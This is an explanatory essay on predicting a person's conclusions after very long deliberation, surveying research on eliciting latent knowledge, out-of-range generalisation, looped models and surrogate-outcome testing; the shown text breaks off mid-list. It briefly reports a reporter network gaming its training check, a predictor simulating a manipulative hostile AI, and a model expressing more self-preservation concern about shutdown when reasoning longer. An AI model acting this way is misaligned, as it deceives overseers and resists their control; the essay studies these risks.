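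Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They therefore show that a perfect fit doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, but they don't estimate how often training would produce a simulator. Christiano reports that a large share of optimistic machine-learning researchers expect sufficiently capable models to generalise honestly. He has mostly avoided relying on this because he fears the models would learn to game the loss instead.

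The distinction works differently for Ana's rating, because the developer wants a prediction of a human answer. A network that honestly reported its own view of the street would be wrong wherever Ana would still disagree after 1,000 hours. To answer the developer's question honestly, the network has to give its best estimate of what Ana would conclude after that time. The counterpart of the human simulator is a network that predicts what somebody in a hurry would guess she would conclude. Suppose the developer has no long answers, and so asks people to spend 10 minutes guessing what they would conclude after 1,000 hours and trains the network on their guesses. The network could then fit its data perfectly by predicting the 10-minute guesses, without ever predicting what people would conclude after 1,000 hours.

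Human mistakes also affect the two cases differently. In the vault, a mistaken label trains the reporter toward a wrong answer. Ana's predictor should learn the mistakes she makes at 10 minutes, but she would correct some of them in the third hour and keep others through all 1,000 hours. If the data end at 10 minutes, the only evidence of which mistakes she would correct is any resemblance they have to mistakes that people correct sooner.

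Attempts to change the inductive bias have met counterexamples. A human simulator ignores much of the information inside the system, so one might reward reporters whose answers respond more to changes in that information. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that could defeat this by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories consistent with the vault video. Its answers would vary a great deal without becoming honest.

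Christiano proposed a different training procedure, meant to stop the network from favouring predicted human answers just because it already needs a model of humans for other purposes. He soon wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of further work with him, describes many problems with the procedure and ways to patch some of them.

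Looking inside the network may help more. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple statistical readouts of the models' internal activity usually recovered the correct answer, even when the output was wrong. So researchers can sometimes detect when a model contains one answer and outputs another. With Ana, such a readout could perhaps reveal that the network was reporting its own estimate of the traffic as hers. A readout for her long-deliberation answer would be much harder to build, because a developer would need known examples of that answer to identify the right signal.

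### Whether pretraining raises the training limit

The best reply to these worries is that Ana's timed ratings would be a tiny part of what the network learns from. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and add the timed answers later. Much of that text took far longer than 10 minutes to produce. A mathematics paper may contain the results of a year's thought about one problem, and a public inquiry into a road scheme can easily take more than 1,000 hours. If such work counts toward the training limit, that limit may already exceed the target time, and the extrapolation ratio of 6,000 would greatly exaggerate the problem.

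How far this helps depends on the question. The reply is strong for the traffic question because other towns have closed streets, and people have spent months counting the cars and writing up what happened. A network that has learned from those reports may already contain much of what Ana would discover in her first few weeks of research.

People who have thought for years about the value of a quiet street have written plenty about it but don't agree. Two people can each spend a career on what makes a city good to live in and reach opposite views. The network would have to predict which of them Ana would come to resemble, and there is no record of what Ana thinks about anything after 1,000 hours. The writers also chose their subjects, and many who changed their minds halfway or lost interest never published. So the training limit may be years for one part of her question and still 10 minutes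 for another.

Finished work rarely records its author's first impression, so a network can learn from it what long deliberation produces, but not how deliberation changes a particular person's opinion. Dated drafts, diaries and long-running discussions do record such changes, and would help a predictor more than their share of the training text suggests.

The network must also connect this material to T. The timed answers have labels such as "10 minutes", but a published inquiry usually has no label for the hours of thought behind it. The network could learn to imitate people's timed ratings and to write reports as two separate skills, and increasing T might never make it use the second.

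Dates are a comparable case, because a model's training text comes from many dates but never from the future. When Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for text from future years, it tended to write as if from the present. When they gave it newspaper excerpts to judge, it often called an article inauthentic if it was dated after 2022 but accepted the same article with an earlier date. The effect was erratic, since an article could be rejected with the date 2050 and accepted with 2100. They take this as only weak evidence that the model treated text about the future as fiction, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model. Still, a network might similarly treat "after 1,000 hours of thought" as the opening of a story about a very thoughtful person.

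The other experiment by Harris and colleagues is more encouraging. They trained a language model on political articles, each labelled as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative, then asked for articles under the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in that training. The model treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with the labels shuffled. It must have learned the meaning of "unbiased" in earlier training and connected it with the new labels. But the original model, before any training on slanted articles, scored 82.0% with the same instruction. Training on short deliberations might similarly weaken a connection the network already had between long thought and its results. An AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles did the scoring, so Harris and colleagues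 treat the figures only as indications of direction.

To strengthen the connection, a developer could label the pretraining text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest attaching the date and source to every document, so that a user can later ask for a future date in a format the model has learned to rely on. Here, the label would be an estimate of the hours spent on each text, perhaps 5,000 for a doctoral thesis and a few minutes for an online comment. But theses and comments also have different authors, and a thesis has supervisors and examiners. The network could therefore learn to associate long deliberation with academics, and when asked what Ana would conclude after long deliberation, it might return the opinion of a transport researcher.

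### Predicting text written by AI

Pretraining text also carries a risk that the timed answers don't. AI systems produce more and more writing, and the better a piece of work is, the more likely it may be to come from one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. A model that predicts the rest of a 2022 game that strong should therefore predict computer moves, even if the user wanted to know what a person would play.

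A request for the results of 1,000 hours of work could have the same effect. Suppose that AI systems wrote 10,000 of 100,000 reports on street plans, and people wrote the other 90,000. Suppose also that 1 in 50 of the AI reports is as thorough as 1,000 hours of work would make it, but only 1 in 1,000 of the human ones is. Then there are 200 thorough AI reports and 90 thorough human ones, so AI systems wrote 10% of all the reports but 69% of the thorough ones. A network that infers the author from the thoroughness of the text would mostly predict AI writing, and might do so even with Ana's name in the prompt.

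GPT-3.5 already showed signs of such inferences. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, it wrote a short essay on the future of AI and said at the end that the author was an AI writer. Its developers had trained it further to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

In the mild version of this problem, the predictor predicts the wrong author. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned that it could start to predict a powerful AI system with harmful aims. Such a system might publish text designed to manipulate whoever reads it, and even a rough prediction of that text could be dangerous. This can happen even if the predictor's training data contains no example, as long as the predictor gives some probability to such a system existing and the user asks for something that people are very unlikely to produce. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 in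 10,000 chance that a hostile system already exists and could fake any evidence. If the user asks for something that people had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing, the hostile system becomes the better explanation for it.

The main example Hubinger and colleagues give is a complete solution to the alignment problem within a year, which would be extraordinary. Half a year's work on a street plan is ordinary for a council officer, so this more serious danger adds little to the risk at 1,000 hours, but it grows with the target time. No person can think for a million hours, so a predictor that takes such a request literally has to find some other source for the answer. One remedy Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to ask only for what people would be likely to produce, but that would rule out the very long deliberations for which the proposal is most promising.

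A developer could instead remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the network learns never to predict any. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is reliable, because even a little text that slips through would give the network examples to the contrary. Training only on text from before AI writing became common would be safer in this respect, but it would leave out the newest studies of towns that closed their streets.

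With either remedy, the developer still has to define what should be predicted. If Ana started on the plan today, she would probably ask an AI system to find and summarise the relevant studies. Part of the reasoning behind her final rating would then come from an AI, and an accurate prediction would have to account for it. The developer therefore has to specify which AI tools she may use while deliberating, and the people who supply the timed answers should use the same ones.

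## What happens when models run beyond their training range

Nobody can check a prediction of Ana's 1,000-hour rating, but researchers can test other models on more steps or harder problems than they had in training. On puzzles with a fixed method, some small networks have kept working at hundreds of times their training range. Language models have usually extended much less far, and a few get worse as soon as they leave the range.

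### From small mazes to large ones

Most neural networks pass a question through a fixed stack of layers once before answering. A recurrent network sends its results through the same layers repeatedly, so a user can run it for more steps without retraining it. The number of steps roughly corresponds to thinking time.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on easy problems and then tested them on harder ones. In one task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so 1011 becomes 1101. The networks trained on 32-digit strings. On 40-digit strings, they got 25% to 35% right with about ten steps, as in training, and over 90% right with more steps. On mazes, networks trained on 9×9 grids with 20 steps solved about half of the 13×13 grids in 20 steps and over 70%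 in 25.

Extra steps could also destroy a correct answer. One network found the right path through a maze, kept it for two steps, then changed a few squares. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, and they prevented it with two changes.

The first, which they call recall, gives the network the original problem again at every step, alongside its work so far. Otherwise small errors build up over many steps until the network has lost the problem. The second change is to the training:

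1. Run the network for a random number of steps, which leaves a partial solution.
2. Restart from that partial solution and run for another random number of steps, up to 30 in all.
3. Adjust the network so that the final output comes closer to the right answer, counting only the steps after the restart.

Because the starting point varies, the network has to learn a step that improves a partial solution whenever it is applied, not just at one point in the sequence, such as the fifth step.

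With both changes, networks trained on 32-digit strings solved 97% of 512-digit strings after about 200 steps, while the older design solved none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes and, using 2,000 steps, 74% of 201×201 mazes. With recall but not the new training, they solved 83% of the 59×59 mazes. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801×801 maze that took 20,000 steps, or 667 times the 30 used in training. That is 9.4 doublings, not far short of the 12.6 between 10 minutes and 1,000 hours. On chess puzzles, where a hard puzzle isn't simply a larger easy one, the two changes added only about 4 points of accuracy.

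The maze results seem to strongly support the proposal only when nothing but the size of the maze changes. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, retested the network from Bansal's team. With 3,000 steps, it solved every ordinary test maze up to 99×99. But in all of its training mazes, the starting square had only one way out. When the start could have several, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes, the size it had trained on, fell from 100% to 72%.

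The training mazes also had no loops, and accuracy fell quickly when Knutson and colleagues added some. Running the network for more than 30 steps made no difference. The network seemed to have learned something close to dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends until only the route remains. Its output matched that method's on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. Both left loops in place, because a loop has no dead end to fill. But dead-end filling works when the start has several exits, so the network hadn't learned exactly that method.

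The telephone calls and the traffic count in Ana's later hours are more like the loops than like a larger maze. Knutson and colleagues found that performance on loops improved greatly when even a tiny fraction of the training mazes contained them. A few records of people doing outside research might likewise help a predictor a lot, if someone knows which kinds of research the other records lack.

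### When extra steps are safe

In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign that would show in advance whether more steps will help. They trained several kinds of recurrent network with 16 steps and tested them with up to 128, on puzzles of the same size that needed longer chains of reasoning. Whether the extra steps helped depended on whether the network's internal state settled down.

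Let δₜ be the distance that the state moves at step t, and let Rₜ be all the movement still to come:

Rₜ = δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + δₜ₊₂ + …

Let μₜ be the margin, the distance the state can move in any direction without changing the answer. If Rₜ is smaller than μₜ, no number of further steps can change the answer.

Ana's rating shows why this needs more than shrinking changes. Suppose she is at 0.55 and will vote for the plan if she ends above 0.5. Her rating falls by 0.02 in the next hour and 0.01 in the hour after that. If each fall is half the one before, the falls add up to 0.04, which is less than her margin of 0.05, so she always stays above 0.5. But the falls might instead be 0.02 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The first two falls are the same as before and the later ones keep shrinking, but she drops below 0.5 in the seventh hour.

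In the experiments, networks that settled kept their answers when they ran for longer. On Sudoku puzzles harder than any in training, they solved 19% at 16 steps and 34% with more steps. On long additions, one design that didn't quite settle reached 95% accuracy at 32 steps but fell to 5% at 128. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the term in the training objective that penalised movement at the last step, the networks stopped settling and Sudoku accuracy fell from 34% to 3%.

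A settled answer can still be wrong. One version of the network, which had lost the connections between cells in the same row, column or box, settled more strongly than any other version but solved no puzzles. Settling also wasn't necessary in every task. Knutson and colleagues found that the maze network sometimes alternated between two internal states forever while its answer stayed correct.

Some tasks also require the state to keep changing. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) considers cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a fixed rule updates at every step. A model that settles will stop updating the grid. One model used a stabilising technique borrowed from networks that settle, and was trained on step-by-step runs. It still worked at 60 steps in every repeat of the training. A model predicting Ana's deliberation needs to do some of both, holding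 her rating steady while nothing new turns up and changing it when the traffic count comes in.

### Language models that loop

Researchers have since built the same kind of loop into language models. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small models on invented facts, then asked questions that required chaining several facts together. For example, identifying "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" takes a chain of two facts. After training on chains of up to 12 facts, with 8 passes through the layers, a model could follow chains of 19, but only if it made more passes than in training. A model trained with 6 passes could follow chains of only up to 14.

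Overthinking occurred here too. With each extra pass, the gap between the models' scores for the right answer and the best wrong one grew to a peak and then shrank, however long the chain was. Repeating the input at every step, which had worked for the mazes, did not prevent this. Kohli and colleagues also found that a model's output could stop changing while its predictions were still very uncertain, so stopping when the output looked stable was often too early.

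*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) shows how suddenly such an ability can fail. Its model tracks a series of swaps and outputs where everything ends up. On series of 11 to 19 swaps, longer than any in training, the looped model got everything right 90.6% of the time, compared with 28.1% for a model without a loop. The looped model's accuracy fell to 4.6% on series of 20 to 40 swaps, and beyond 40 it did no better than the model without a loop.

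Those models were trained only on their puzzles. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a family of general language models trained to run their layers up to four times. The table shows the larger reasoning version's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and science.

| Passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
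| Score (%) | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

Anyone who had seen only the first four scores would have expected the curve to level off at about 77%. The smaller version's score fell far less, from 71.6% at four passes to 66.8% at eight. But the models' safety kept improving beyond four passes, so one measure can improve outside the training range while another gets worse.

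*ARLoop* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its model made at most four passes in training, and further passes did not improve its prediction of the next word, even though the developers had optimised a small part of the network specifically for the extra passes.

The next table puts these results together. Each ratio compares the hardest test with the hardest training case, measured by whatever grew.

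| Work | What grew | In training | In the test | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | side of the maze | 9 | 13 | 1.4 | over 70% solved |
| Bansal and colleagues | digits | 32 | 512 | 16 | 97% solved |
| Bansal and colleagues | side of the maze | 9 | 201 | 22 | 74% solved |
| Viakhirev and colleagues | steps on Sudoku | 16 | up to 128 | up to 8 | rises from 19% to 34% |
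| Kohli and colleagues | facts in the chain | 12 | 19 | 1.6 | still works |
| *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* | passes | 4 | 8 | 2 | falls from 76% to 39% |

Distance beyond the training range alone is a poor predictor of success. One network succeeded on mazes at 22 times its training range, while a far more capable one lost half its score at twice its training range.

### Easy questions and weak teachers

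Ana's predictor has to learn from hurried answers and then output considered ones. *DART* (2026) credits Zhiqing Sun and colleagues with posing the general question of how models trained only on human answers can solve problems harder than those they learned from.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues trained a model to score solutions to competition mathematics problems, using human-supervised examples from only the easiest three of five difficulty levels. They then used its scores to pick solutions to harder problems. Their best system correctly answered 52.5% of a standard set of 500 test problems. The ability to judge solutions seems to transfer to harder problems more easily than the ability to write them.

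In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on easy questions and another on hard ones, then tested both on hard questions. Training on easy questions usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard ones did. But the benefit started to decline when the test questions were much harder than the training questions.

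Hase's team used correct answers to easy questions. Ana's hurried ratings are closer to the labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They had a small model label a set of questions, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two the stronger model had closed:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

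The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2 recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It recovered close to 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. Student models typically recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, which is the task most like rating a street plan.

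Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be too easy. GPT-4's training data probably already included many correct human answers to similar questions, so the weak teacher's labels may only have brought out an ability it already had. And GPT-2's mistakes may be harder to imitate than a human's, because language models are trained on so much human writing. Both concerns apply to Ana's predictor, which has no record of her later views and could learn to copy the mistakes in her 10-minute answers very well.

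In all three studies, success meant getting the right answer, whereas Ana's predictor should outgrow only the mistakes that she would outgrow herself.

### Longer reasoning before an answer

Since 2024, many language models have written out their reasoning before answering, and users can often set its maximum length. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily each time the computing used for an answer was multiplied. A person who improves with every doubling of time would show a similar curve.

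More reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes several such cases. In one, a model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant probability that they are particular varieties, and asked how many fruits there are. Claude models were more likely to use the probability in their answer when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were less easily distracted but tended to mistake a question for a famous problem it resembled.

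Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. At first, models relied mainly on hours of study. As they reasoned for longer, some gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Giving the models worked examples largely corrected this. These were 2025 models, and later ones may not be misled by the same questions, but a similar error could happen in long deliberation about the street plan. Someone who keeps looking for considerations after finding the important ones will find less important ones, and may give them too much weight.

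Longer reasoning can change what a model favours as well as what it calculates. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned longer about being shut down. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that examined its high-level preferences would choose to modify them. Their early tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested that this instability increases with scale. A predictor's own preferences shouldn't affect its forecast of Ana's, but they could if it starts working out its own view about the street.

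T, the time Ana has in the imagined deliberation, is easy to confuse with the amount of computing a reasoning model uses to predict her answer. The model might need thousands of words of reasoning to predict what she will say after 30 seconds, because people's first reactions can be hard to guess, but very few to predict that after 1,000 hours of deliberation she would still reject a plan to demolish the town hall.

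The length of a model's reasoning does not correspond to any set number of hours of Ana's deliberation. Her hours include sleep, forgetting, boredom and conversations, and she learns new facts whenever she leaves her desk. A model without access to the street can reason for a million words and still not know how many vans use it. It can also write in a few seconds what would take her an hour.

### Telling a model how long a person has

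Nunes and colleagues tested the two quantities separately, using the house rules that people had judged either within 4 seconds or after at least 15. In the first set of experiments, they changed only what the prompts told language models about time. One group of prompts included a reminder that the participant had 4 seconds, and the other included a reminder to reflect for 15 seconds. Each model answered immediately in both cases, so it used the same amount of computation.

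The reminders had no significant effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. The table gives the share of "violation" verdicts for people and for the other two models, first with 4 seconds and then with 15.

| | Only the wording broken | Only the purpose broken |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 52% → 67% | 43% → 26% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 54% → 70% | 46% → 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89% → 98% | 18% → 24% |

Gemini matched people closely on the first kind of case but hardly changed on the second, where Claude moved in the wrong direction. Of four more recent small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted as people do on both counts, but GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave the purpose more weight when given longer, whereas people give it less. These effects also varied with the prompt's wording. The human results appeared in 2023, so a model could have learned the pattern from text about the experiment.

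Nunes and colleagues regard a model that ignores the reminder as competent, because mentioning a deadline in the prompt doesn't make the model short of time. But a developer who wants to predict timed judgments needs a model that responds to the stated time exactly as people respond to real time. Here the models gave conflicting results even for the difference between 4 and 15 seconds.

In another experiment, Nunes and colleagues removed the reminders and tested five models available by July 2026 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 5 and an open model, GPT-OSS, shifted towards the purpose of the rule.

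When a guest broke the wording of a rule, the share of people who saw a violation rose by 48 points in the hurried group and by 66 in the delayed group. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase shrank with more reasoning, from 79 points at low effort to 69 at high effort. So, at least on these questions, increasing a model's reasoning effort is no substitute for telling it that a person has more time. But the models were giving their own verdicts. A model that reasoned at length about what people would say might do better.

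### Tasks that take people hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, using the time that a skilled person would need for it. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine-learning research and computer security. METR fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, b says how steeply success declines, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The model then completes 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. If the curve continued to hold, it would complete under 2% of 1,000-hour tasks.

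In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It has timed people on only a few of its longest tasks and estimated the human time for the rest, so the lengths of those tasks are also uncertain.

Still, a 16-hour horizon is 96 times as long as the 10 minutes at which Ana's data stop, and reaching 1,000 hours would take only about six more doublings. A model that can finish two days of skilled work could gather studies of car-free streets, build a traffic model and check its figures. This is good evidence that AI systems can stay on track in some long pieces of work.

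The horizon doesn't show how far a model has gone beyond its training, because developers may train on tasks as long as METR's. More importantly for Ana, METR can score its tasks. A program passes or fails its tests, and a model can often run its own tests as it works and correct its mistakes. A model has no such tests to run while judging what a town centre is for, and if two careful people reach different conclusions, a scorer has no grounds for failing either. Even a horizon of 1,000 hours would show only that a model can do work of that length, not that it can predict what Ana would conclude after deliberating for that long.

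### When going beyond the range worked

Models did best when a harder problem needed more of the same operation. For example, solving a larger maze without loops means filling more dead ends, each in the same way. The most similar parts of Ana's work are the repetitive ones, such as comparing traffic figures for one town after another.

Letting a model run for longer was seldom enough on its own. The maze networks also needed training that prepared them for extra steps, and the training that worked differed between tasks. Repeating the problem at each step prevented overthinking on mazes but not on chains of facts.

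Language models trained on easy questions could answer harder ones, and models trained by a weaker teacher could outperform it, when they had probably already learned the relevant ability. On ordinary language tasks, they closed much of the gap between the weak teacher and a model trained on correct answers, but they closed little of it when predicting human preferences. For the street plan, this again suggests that a model would predict the person's conclusions about traffic better than their conclusions about the value of quiet.

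In all of these experiments, the researchers also had the answers to the hard problems. Bansal's team could see that the old networks failed on 59×59 mazes and keep changing the design until a new one succeeded. A user of Ouro can see from the scores at eight passes that it is better to stop at four. Many of the successes came partly from such choices, so they probably overstate how well a first attempt would do without them. A developer choosing how far to run a predictor of Ana's rating would have no score at 1,000 hours to guide the choice.

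## Testing a predictor whose target is never observed

Several tests can expose a bad predictor without any 1,000-hour answers. The most direct one uses real answers that people give after deliberating for as long as they can.

### Hiding the longest answers

Suppose a developer has ratings of many street plans made after 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 10 minutes, 1 hour and 10 hours. In a held-out-time test, the developer trains a predictor only on the ratings up to 10 minutes, then scores it at 1 hour, an extrapolation ratio of 6, and at 10 hours, a ratio of 60. Plotting the error against the ratio shows how quickly the predictions get worse beyond the training data.

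The target lies at a ratio of 6,000, far off the edge of that plot. Retraining on all the ratings brings it closer, because a training limit of 10 hours leaves a ratio of 100. With answers at a few more time limits, the developer can rehearse a jump of that size:

| Train up to | Score at | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 100 |
| 36 seconds | 1 hour | 100 |
| 6 minutes | 10 hours | 100 |
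| 10 hours | 1,000 hours (no answers to score against) | 100 |

If the typical error is about 0.08 in all three rehearsals, the size of the jump seems to matter more than where it starts, which is some reason to expect about 0.08 in the last row too. If the error climbs from 0.05 to 0.08 to 0.12, the last row will probably be worse than 0.12, and the developer will again have to extrapolate from a few points. Even if the errors are equal, the error in the last row could still be different, because no rehearsal includes the kinds of work, such as commissioning a traffic count, that people would start only after 10 hours.

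The developer also has to decide how many long answers to pay for. Suppose a disagreement means that a prediction differs by more than 0.15 from the rating a person gives after 10 hours of thought. The developer collects these ratings for 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Three disagreements would raise the bound to about 2.6%. Getting a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no disagreements, or 30,000 hours of thought.

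The bound applies only to ratings made after 10 hours, by people and on questions like those in the sample. If all the cases were street plans, it doesn't apply to hospital budgets. It also assumes that the cases are independent. If all 300 ratings depend on whether online shopping keeps taking trade from town centres, the predictor could get them all right by guessing correctly on that one question. If the developer tries twenty predictors and keeps the one that made no errors, the 300 cases have been used to choose the predictor, and a valid bound requires 300 new ones.

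### What online companies have learned

Online companies run a similar test when they check whether a short experiment's result matches a long one's. They try a change on some users for a week or two, but care about its effect months later. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a workshop. Users in these experiments spend the time using a product, not thinking about a question, so the experiments can't show how Ana's opinion would develop. But few other fields have compared so many short-run results with long-run ones.

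In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts found it hard to beat the simplest forecast, which assumes that the later effect on a measure will equal the early one. A predictor of Ana's rating should be tested against a similar forecast that just repeats her last answer. If it doesn't predict her answers at 1 hour and 10 hours any better than that, its forecast for 1,000 hours deserves little trust.

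The exceptions are closer to the problem the proposal is meant to solve. Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that favour quality, and the rules against clickbait and pages full of ads made the most difference. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead demoted videos it classed as trashy. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they watched more than a comparison group.

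The experts think such reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make interesting reading. But the reversals are concentrated in a few kinds of change, including changes in content quality, where first impressions are a poor guide. An agreement rate of 95% over all questions could therefore hide a much lower rate on the questions where somebody would want a prediction of long deliberation. A developer should score those questions separately, which requires more long answers. Companies rarely have enough long experiments either, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that the companies' checks often have little power to detect misleading short-run measures.

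### Borrowing the long run from other people

Medicine has an older version of this problem. A trial of a cancer drug may take many years to show whether patients live longer, so doctors measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size. Statisticians call this a surrogate outcome. *Model-free Approach to Evaluate a Censored Intermediate Outcome as a Surrogate* (2024) warns that a treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome that matters, or the reverse.

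In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a good surrogate: once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment she had tells us nothing more about her final outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build a method on this condition that combines many short-term measures:

1. In one group of people, assign a treatment at random and record the short-term measures.
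2. In another group, whose long-term outcomes are on record, learn to predict the long-term outcome from the same short-term measures. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compute the index for everyone in the first group, and compare its average between people who had the treatment and people who didn't.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a lottery assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to reproduce this figure from only the early Riverside records, using an index they had fitted to 13,725 people in three other places.

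| Riverside records used | Assuming that the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of records, the index came very close to the actual result, while the simple forecast was nearly double it because the programme's effect faded. With only three months, the index did worse than the simple forecast. The method can therefore work very well, but someone has to find out how many months of records it needs. Athey and colleagues could do this because they had all nine years of records.

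This extrapolation was also short compared with the one in Ana's question. Nine years is six times 18 months, just as an hour is six times 10 minutes. The outcome was average employment over all nine years, so the first 18 months made up a sixth of it.

The method relies on three assumptions, and each has a counterpart in Ana's case. The treatment is a change to the street plan, such as letting vans in before 10 a.m., and the long-term outcome is the 1,000-hour rating.

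| Assumption | Job training | Rating a street plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | A lottery decided who joined the programme | The developer decides at random who sees which version of the plan |
| Surrogacy | The early records capture everything about the programme that bears on later employment | The first 10 minutes capture everything about the change that bears on the 1,000-hour rating |
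| Comparability | People with the same background and early records do equally well later, in Riverside or elsewhere | People with Ana's background and early answers, who did deliberate for 1,000 hours, ended up where she would |

The developer can guarantee only unconfoundedness, by tossing a coin. Surrogacy fails if a change has an effect that people discover late. Suppose the new version sends the diverted cars past a school, and nobody notices in the first 10 minutes. Both versions then get the same early ratings and the same index, although Ana would find out about the school in the third week and turn against the new version. Recording more than a rating makes surrogacy more plausible. If Ana's notes include "check where the cars would go", the index can at least reflect that she has a reason to look.

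Surrogacy can also fail when the early record is complete. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, point out that surrogate and outcome may share an unmeasured cause. Suppose some people are sceptical by temperament, which lowers both their early and final ratings. Among people who give 0.6 after 10 minutes, those who gave only that to the better version are more sceptical on average than those who gave it to the worse one, so they will tend to give lower final ratings. The version then predicts the final rating even among people with the same early rating, which surrogacy rules out.

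Comparability is the hardest condition to satisfy, because step 2 needs a group of people whose answers after 1,000 hours were recorded. Without such a group there is nothing to fit the index to, so the method doesn't extrapolate past the longest recorded time. It relies on people who did deliberate that long, perhaps the members of a public inquiry, and assumes that Ana would have developed as they did.

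Athey and colleagues prove that their two data sets can never refute the three assumptions together. The full Riverside records allowed a test. With 18 months of data, surrogacy passed but comparability failed, since later employment was about one percentage point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with similar records, a larger gap than chance would explain. The estimate was still good, though the assumptions did not guarantee it. Without assuming surrogacy, Athey and colleagues could conclude from the same data only that the effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points. They recommend building a library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in several studies. For deliberation, the library would list kinds of question for which someone had collected answers reached after long deliberation and found that the quick answers predicted them.

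### Checking answers against each other

Consistency checks can reveal some errors without any answers given after long deliberation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. A tester asks a model several questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation, even though nobody knows the answers. If the model's answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong.

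Suppose a predictor gives these four probabilities:

- The chance that Ana's 1,000-hour rating will be above 0.5 is 60%.
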